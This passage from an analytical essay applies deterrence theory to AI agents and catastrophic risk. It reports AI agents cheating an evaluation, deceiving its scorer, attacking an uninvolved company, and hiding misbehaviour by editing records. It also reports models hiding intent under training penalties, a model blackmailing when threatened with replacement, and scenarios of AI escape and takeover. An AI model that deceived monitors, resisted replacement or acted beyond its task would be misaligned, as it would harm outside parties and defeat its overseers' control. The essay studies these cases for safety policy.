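The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the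 scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the solutions.

The agents expected a penalty for cheating, and this made them try to hide the cheating from the scorer rather than stop. That led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test.

The agents also weighed consequences quite carefully. Just before handing in its work, one agent considered a risky experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would help only in the 5 per cent of cases where its answer might be wrong, and had perhaps a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining its task, so it dropped the idea. In METR's examples, the agents mostly weighed risks of this kind, to their own tasks. When agents wrote about tampering with their own records, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never to hide from people.

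Agents that expected to fail anyway behaved like Stigler's thief. An agent that had already seen its answer by improper means believed it would be disqualified, so it had no score left to protect. Others looked for agents that were nearly out of time and urged them to run experiments that might wreck their own tasks. One wrote to such an agent that there would be "NO scoring value loss" for it and that hundreds of others would benefit. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way.

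Some of these agents gained nothing for themselves, and one described its contribution as altruistic. An agent that sacrifices its own score for the group resembles a terrorist who dies for a cause. Deterring such an agent would require threatening the group's project, as Trager and Zagorcheva recommend for committed terrorists.

The agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. These agents ran on a few closely related models, so their choices were far from independent, but not all of them joined. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote one that refused because it thought the attack was wrong. It wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't",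 and did not mention fear of punishment in the quoted reasoning.

Knowing that an act is forbidden is different from expecting to be punished for it. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and without anyone monitoring the agents' reasoning, and METR's account doesn't suggest that anyone had threatened the agents with consequences. The incident therefore resembles Mearsheimer and Walt's account of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, in which Saddam attacked without having received a clear warning.

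### Is there any deterrence in the record?

Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, compared 18 incidents involving AI agents with 11 families of criminological theory. The incidents include the Hugging Face attack, four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during security tests, and tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

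They conclude that classical deterrence does not apply to these incidents, because it requires an offender who anticipates a sanction. The consequences fell on the agent's developer and the victims, not on the agent. Theories about opportunity fit much better because they explain an offence by a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to prevent it, whatever the offender wanted.

This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it sounds. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied only incidents in which an agent departed from a rule and someone made it public. Some agents in these incidents refused to take part or stopped, but if a threat had prevented an incident altogether, it would not appear in the record. Bowen's problem with terrorists applies here too, since only the failures of deterrence are easy to see. The agents that tried to fool a scorer also seem to be a partial exception, because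 they expected a sanction, though only a bad mark from a program.

The criminological concept of restrictive deterrence fits those agents better. It describes offenders who respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend rather than stopping, such as a drug dealer who learns to recognise undercover police. Some of the agents in the British tests behaved similarly. When challenged, one edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

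Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the same idea to training. Developers can penalise a model when its written reasoning reveals an intention to break a rule. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), models penalised in this way learned to hide the intention and went on misbehaving. Anthropic also found that this kind of pressure made the reasoning of one line of models much less useful for monitoring. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the resemblance to human offenders only as an analogy, because nobody has shown that the two behaviours have the same cause.

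In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 100 of every 1,000 runs and monitors catch 80 of them. After training with penalties, it misbehaves in 90 runs, but the monitors catch only 18. Known cases have fallen by more than three quarters and misbehaviour by only a tenth, so the developer could think the training worked much better than it did. For this reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid want developers to keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals they use for monitoring.

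A training penalty differs from a threat. A threat works only if the system anticipates the penalty and wants to avoid it, whereas training changes the system's behaviour whether or not it anticipates anything. Developers who train out a bad habit have therefore not deterred the system. But a system that can tell when it is in training might anticipate the penalty and behave well only during training.

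### Unaware, indifferent or acting a part

An AI system might ignore a threat because it does not anticipate punishment, because it anticipates punishment but does not care, or because it is acting out a role in which the threat is part of the story. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should change the system's behaviour |
|---|---|
| It does not anticipate punishment | Telling it clearly about a credible penalty |
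| It anticipates punishment but does not care | Threatening something else, which it does care about |
| It is acting out a role | Changing the story, even if the penalty stays the same |

Today's best models can anticipate a penalty. The ExploitGym agents deduced one from a research paper, and in *Instrumental Choices* a Gemini model wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." But models may seldom think about penalties unless something prompts them to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in 1,680 in which a model clearly recognised that it might be in a test. The model followed the rules in ten of those 11, no better than the 95 per cent rate across all runs.

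The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that AI systems are indifferent to threats. The agents cared about their scores and about helping one another, and they went ahead even though they knew the attack was wrong. But nobody had threatened them with deletion or retraining, so we cannot tell whether such a threat would have mattered to them. They seem to have cared most about finishing the task, and if so, only a threat to the task itself might have stopped them.

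Role-playing probably explains part of the older results. A model that reads about an executive's affair and learns that it will be replaced by five o'clock is in a situation that resembles a thriller, and Payne explicitly asked his models to play a part. Yet Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it concluded that it was in a test. If it had only been acting, it should have been at least as willing to blackmail a fictional man as a real one. It may have expected someone to judge its behaviour in a test, which would resemble deterrence, or it may have learned in training to behave especially well when a situation looks like a test, which would not.

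Anthropic's own incidents show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as one reason to blame the set-up of the test more than the model. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards the simulation explanation. When told in follow-up experiments that no outside observer would see its answers, the model was more willing to admit that it might have done harm. This suggests that it took an audience into account, though Lemieux and Abouzeid call the evidence ambiguous.

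If a system mistakenly believed that nothing was real, any threat would be useless, because the system would think the punishment was fictional too. To separate this explanation from others, researchers could give the same model the same blocked task and vary only whether it was threatened with a penalty, what the penalty would take away, and how much reason it had to believe that anyone would carry it out.

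## Is one undeterrable actor enough, and what stops it if threats do not?

The Sufficiency premise holds that one undeterrable capable actor is enough for a catastrophe. Bostrom shows how much this depends on the weapon by imagining two that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to build. One is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and the other is a biological agent that could kill billions of people after a release in one place. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction in the nuclear case, although groups like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. In the biological case he expects civilization to end within a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

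Matthew Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, in which two groups together make an average of 0.6 attempts a year, gives a rough idea of the difference. If half of these succeeded, Bostrom's bomb would wreck about three city centres in ten years, which would be dreadful, but civilization would survive. With the pathogen, there would be an even chance of civilization ending within 2.3 years. That is probably too pessimistic, because most groups that want a bomb do not want billions of people dead. If only one attempt in a hundred came from people who did, it would take 230 years to reach an even chance.

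The table gives the chance of a catastrophe that takes one, ten or a hundred successful attacks, assuming that the attackers act independently.

| Expected number of successes | One is enough | Ten needed | A hundred needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 54% | practically zero |
| 100 | practically certain | practically certain | 51% |

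With three expected successes, a catastrophe is almost certain if one is enough and very unlikely if it takes ten. Imitation would make ten attacks more likely than the table suggests. Even so, it would take a great many small bombs to meet Bostrom's standard of devastation through deaths alone. Fifteen per cent of humanity is 1.2 billion people, so if each bomb killed 50,000, it would take 24,000 bombs. Far fewer might halve the world's GDP for a decade, since people would flee the cities after the first few explosions.

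### How far does one success spread?

Unlike a bomb, a disease keeps spreading after the attack, so whether one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on the defences as well as the weapon. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people. If the reproduction number stays at 2, the twentieth round of infections alone will reach about 100 million people. If clean air, testing and isolation bring the number down to 0.9, the outbreak will die out after about 1,000 cases in total, and at 0.5 after about 200.

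Defences also have to arrive in time. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, by which time at least 1.5 million people had died. If each round of infection took a week, twenty rounds would take less than half the time from publication to authorisation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have the advantage in biology and in cyberattacks on power and water systems. They say that a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and that many utilities run old software they cannot easily update. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. They acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient.

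Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that one person could cause a loss of control over AI by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an early agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable, but Hugging Face shut them out and the intrusion did not spread. If a system could copy itself to new computers faster than people could delete the copies, releasing it once might be enough to cause a loss of control.

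### When the first attacker wins

An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly could still make its owner very dangerous. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) expects that the first AI systems with general human-level abilities will follow the orders of whoever controls them. The first group to have one could use it to stop everyone else from building another, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. But sabotaging every rival project might start a nuclear war, so the group may hesitate. If it does, more and more groups would get systems that can improve themselves. Any of them could order its system to build up abilities and factories in secret, then destroy the group's rivals before they did the same.

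Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which the first to attack probably wins. It is worse in one respect than Bostrom's easy-bomb world, because the attacker need not be apocalyptic. Someone who destroys a city with an easy bomb can expect prison or death, but the winner of Herd's contest expects to survive and rule. In the inequality, r is close to zero for everyone because nobody would be left to retaliate. Q falls too, because a rival may attack anyone who waits.

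Suppose a leader values peace at 50, victory at 100 and destruction at −100, and that an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success. Attacking is then worth 20 to him. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking first, and any such attack would destroy him, waiting is worth 22 with four rivals and 16 with five, so he waits with four and attacks with five. His rivals can make the same calculation, so he should expect each of them to attack with a probability higher than 5 per cent. This fits Herd's conclusion that the world could survive a handful of such systems, but not indefinitely.

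One reader objected that the scenario contradicts itself. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act cannot be very hard, because it would be such an attack. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people may put it off until someone more ruthless attacks first. That answer is convincing, because people can be able to attack without being willing to. It is less certain that anyone could prepare such an attack in secret, since factories need land, materials and electricity, and rivals with equally capable AI systems would be looking for them.

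### Could more capable actors be safer?

Another reader replied to Herd that more parties should make an attack less attractive, because more of them might retaliate. If each rival has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing the attack in time and striking back, the attacker escapes retaliation 70 per cent of the time with one rival, 34 per cent with three and 4 per cent with nine. Extra rivals can therefore make the world safer when the attacker fears retaliation. Otherwise they help only if they can stop him, and each of them may be undeterrable too.

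Herd answered that the number of rivals matters little even with nuclear weapons, where any one of them can destroy the attacker. He thought it would matter even less with AI, because an attack might be too subtle to provoke a response. The calculation also assumes that each rival's chance of responding is independent of the others'. A trick that kept one rival from detecting an attack would probably work on the rest, so nine rivals would deter an attacker hardly better than one.

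Political scientists had made a similar case for nuclear weapons much earlier. In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (1982), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker argued that a dispute is most likely to turn nuclear when only one side has the bomb, because that side need not fear nuclear retaliation. Letting the other side acquire the bomb could therefore lower the risk of war. They defended proliferation only to states with nuclear-armed rivals.

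If the only dangerous pairs of states are those in which one has the bomb and the other does not, the danger rises and then falls as the bomb spreads. Among ten states, there are nine such pairs when one state has the bomb, 25 when five have it, and none when all ten do, so the world would have to pass through the most dangerous stage before all ten had it.

The case also depends on every owner being deterrable. Suppose a state has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of using the bomb against an unarmed rival and a 0.1 per cent chance against an armed one. If the rival gets the bomb and is equally cautious, the total yearly risk falls from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival's leader is undeterrable, and such a leader has a 5 per cent chance each year of using the bomb, the total rises to about 0.7 per cent. When small groups have pathogens, no gain from deterrence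 offsets this risk, because their enemies may not know whom to retaliate against.

### Keeping the number of capable actors small

Bostrom lists four ways the world could avoid devastation by such a weapon, none of which relies on threatening the attacker: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing them so closely that nobody can carry out an attack, and governing the world effectively. He thinks the first two have limited promise.

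Bostrom thinks that stopping technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe, but that some techniques are not worth having. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller and cheaper process would make bombs easier to build and barely lower the price of nuclear power. He suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Some scientists have already called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, whose reversed molecular structures might let them evade the immune system. Bostrom also wants to speed up protective technologies and slow down the weapons they protect against, so that the protection comes first.

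These measures mostly delay a catastrophe. In Bostrom's easy-bomb story, neither secrecy nor bans on materials work for long. Screening laboratory staff helps only while the weapon still takes a laboratory to make, which might be a few years.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, inspectors would check the chips' locations, and chips could stop working if they left an approved country. This would make it hard for a terrorist group to train a powerful model, but the group could download an open-weight one, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Chip controls therefore offer little protection against small groups unless developers also keep the most dangerous models off the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues do want developers to protect their models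 from theft and to refuse dangerous requests.

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on steering technology too early. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopelessly complicated to the owner but not to a good mechanic. The comparison makes the task seem too easy, because mechanics have seen many broken cars but nobody has seen a technology destroy its civilization. A detailed map would also show an apocalyptic group where to look. Szilard faces the same problem in Bostrom's story when he tries to warn his colleagues.

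Keeping the number of capable actors small also has political drawbacks. It leaves great power with those who already have the technology, and the last resort against a government that refuses to comply is preventive war.

### Stopping an attack or surviving it

Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends once affordable protection keeps the damage within acceptable limits, but he doubts such protection is possible against nuclear explosions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which spent heavily on trying to intercept Soviet missiles and never came close to a reliable defense. Protection against disease is more promising, because clean indoor air and early detection work against many pathogens and are worth having even if nobody ever attacks.

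Denial is only as good as the weakest defence. Suppose there are five ways to cause mass death. Defences stop 99.9 per cent of attempts at four of them, but only 50 per cent at the fifth. A group that tries the fifth has a 50 per cent chance of success, and improving the other four defences would not lower it.

Resilience means limiting the damage that a successful attack does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hackers could burn out transformers in the power grid that take years to replace. A stock of spares could shorten the resulting disaster from years to weeks. If three attacks were expected to succeed, and such measures meant that a catastrophe took ten successes instead of one, its probability would fall from 95 to 0.1 per cent. Making attackers slightly rarer would reduce it much less. It is uncertain how resilient a society could become to a pathogen designed to kill everyone, because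 its designer would take the known defences into account.

### Giving actors more to lose

Motives are easier to change when there are few capable actors. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let a state destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, for instance by tracking its submarines. Each state would then have an ordinary reason to strike first, because it would fear that the other will. Bostrom thinks this would be much less alarming if the two got on as well as Finland and Sweden do. Making a few governments more peaceful is hard, but easier than changing the motives of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

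Suppose that two of the nine nuclear leaders each have a 1 per cent chance every year of using nuclear weapons, and the other seven have a 0.05 per cent chance each. The total is 2.35 per cent a year. If security guarantees and trade brought the two dangerous leaders down to 0.1 per cent each, the total would fall to 0.55 per cent. Giving AI systems rights, so that they have a stake in peace, would work in a similar way.

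Offering desperate leaders better prospects can also reward threats. If governments make such offers to every leader who seems desperate, others will learn to seem desperate, like Schelling's man on the porch. To avoid this, a government would have to offer safety to everyone who keeps the peace, not only to those who threaten to break it. Neither offer would influence a person who wants everyone dead, and a catastrophe requires only one such person among the few who can cause it.

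### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective preventive policing could deal with a weapon that almost anyone can make. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 a year per person, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of its GDP.

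A system for catching attackers before they act would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would attack, and that the system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000. It would catch 7,920 attackers and accuse 8 million innocent people, about a thousand for every attacker caught. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, people would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. It would still miss 80 attackers, enough to destroy 80 cities if each could destroy one. If a single attack could end civilization, the system would need to catch more than 99.99 per cent of attackers to have an even chance of stopping them all.

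Every country would need such a system, because a single country without one could be the source of a pandemic. Bostrom therefore wants global governance strong enough to compel governments that refuse. He admits that this is a lot to ask, since decades of fear of nuclear war have brought only limited disarmament. Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because the system would take years to build and governments might have only hours or days of warning before a blogger explains how to make the weapon. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

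He concedes that surveillance on this scale could protect a dictatorship from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unpopular, and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Such surveillance might also make a government's own leaders harder to deter. Rulers now have to worry about elections, protests and coups, and they would have much less to fear if they could see every plot against them.

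Ćirković adds that surveillance could slide into totalitarianism, which he believes turns people into apocalyptic actors, and that governments would then respond with more surveillance. The strength of this objection depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stopped 99 per cent of attackers, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. If it stopped only 30 per cent, which is closer to what a real police force might manage, an increase of 43 per cent would be enough. The objection is therefore weaker against Bostrom's imagined system than against the partial systems governments are more likely to build.

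### Reducing the number of people who want destruction

Ćirković also proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people who already want mass destruction, partly to avoid Bostrom's surveillance system. He accepts that this would not reduce the number of such people to zero, but thinks it would buy time. Bostrom expects little from such efforts, since he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk.

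Ćirković responds that he expects even very destructive technologies to require a minimum number of people working together. If a plot needs five people who share an aim, halving the number of people with that aim cuts the number of possible five-person teams to about 1/32 of what it was. But this assumes that every member must share the aim, which was not true of Aum Shinrikyo. If one leader can recruit four helpers who merely obey, halving the number of leaders only halves the number of plots. Opposing totalitarianism is worthwhile for other reasons and requires no surveillance, so the idea has little downside even if its effect is small.

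### Deterring states and restricting everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues apply deterrence and non-proliferation to different actors. Threats are supposed to restrain powerful states, while controls on chips, models and dangerous information keep terrorists from becoming capable, because terrorists are less predictable. They say their form of deterrence "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors". They therefore accept that some actors are undeterrable and try to stop the number of capable actors from growing.

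The part of "Superintelligence Strategy" that applies to states is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and covertly interfering with the model's training, then move to open cyberattacks on the data centre, and finally bomb it. A state that expects this should not try.

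Despite the comparison with nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies mostly on denial. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it pre-emption in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteurs act because a project threatens them, not to avenge an attack, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can identify them afterwards. Denial has an advantage against undeterrable governments, because a data centre without power stops working even if its owner doesn't care about punishment.

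The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would be enough to deter a rival. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that the threat must outweigh what the other side could gain and that the other side must respond to incentives. A government that expects either to rule the world or to be at a rival's mercy has a great deal to gain, and sabotage would probably only delay it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises that simulate the race between the United States and China, each side commonly sabotages the other and both carry on more slowly. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would have to include wider attacks, which would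 turn denial into punishment and make escalation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that pursues superintelligence at all costs. Its opponents would increase the pressure in steps, forcing it to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. If it still refused to negotiate, the others would know its intentions and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would go that far. The steps would probably slow such a state down, but if its government were truly undeterrable, the last step would presumably be war, as in the argument for invading Iraq.

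Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask whom a state should punish if a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it. They add that nuclear weapons cannot launch themselves, whereas an AI system might escape its owner's control. One reply is that sabotage does not require identifying an attacker. That is true of a large data centre that everyone can see, but it does not help against agents that have already spread to thousands of ordinary computers, because there is no single project left to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney support the non-proliferation part of the strategy.

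MAIM also needs at least one side to be nearly desperate. China would have to fear American superintelligence so much that it preferred the risk of war to waiting, which is the position of an actor with a very low Q. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The whole sequence then has about a 25 per cent chance. The estimates are only his judgement, but they show that MAIM could fail because China is too cautious to attack or because the United States is too determined to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja point to a third danger, that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its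 rivals' systems.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing might be justified if a rival were certain to race, but that this certainty is implausible, and that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. A government that races because it thinks its rival is undeterrable may therefore make that rival harder to deter.

MIRI proposes to intervene much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the data centres that gather large numbers of them. Governments could monitor these sites more easily than progress inside an AI company. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. The proposal would also aim to prevent powerful states from getting the capability, instead of relying on their fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that approach for terrorists.
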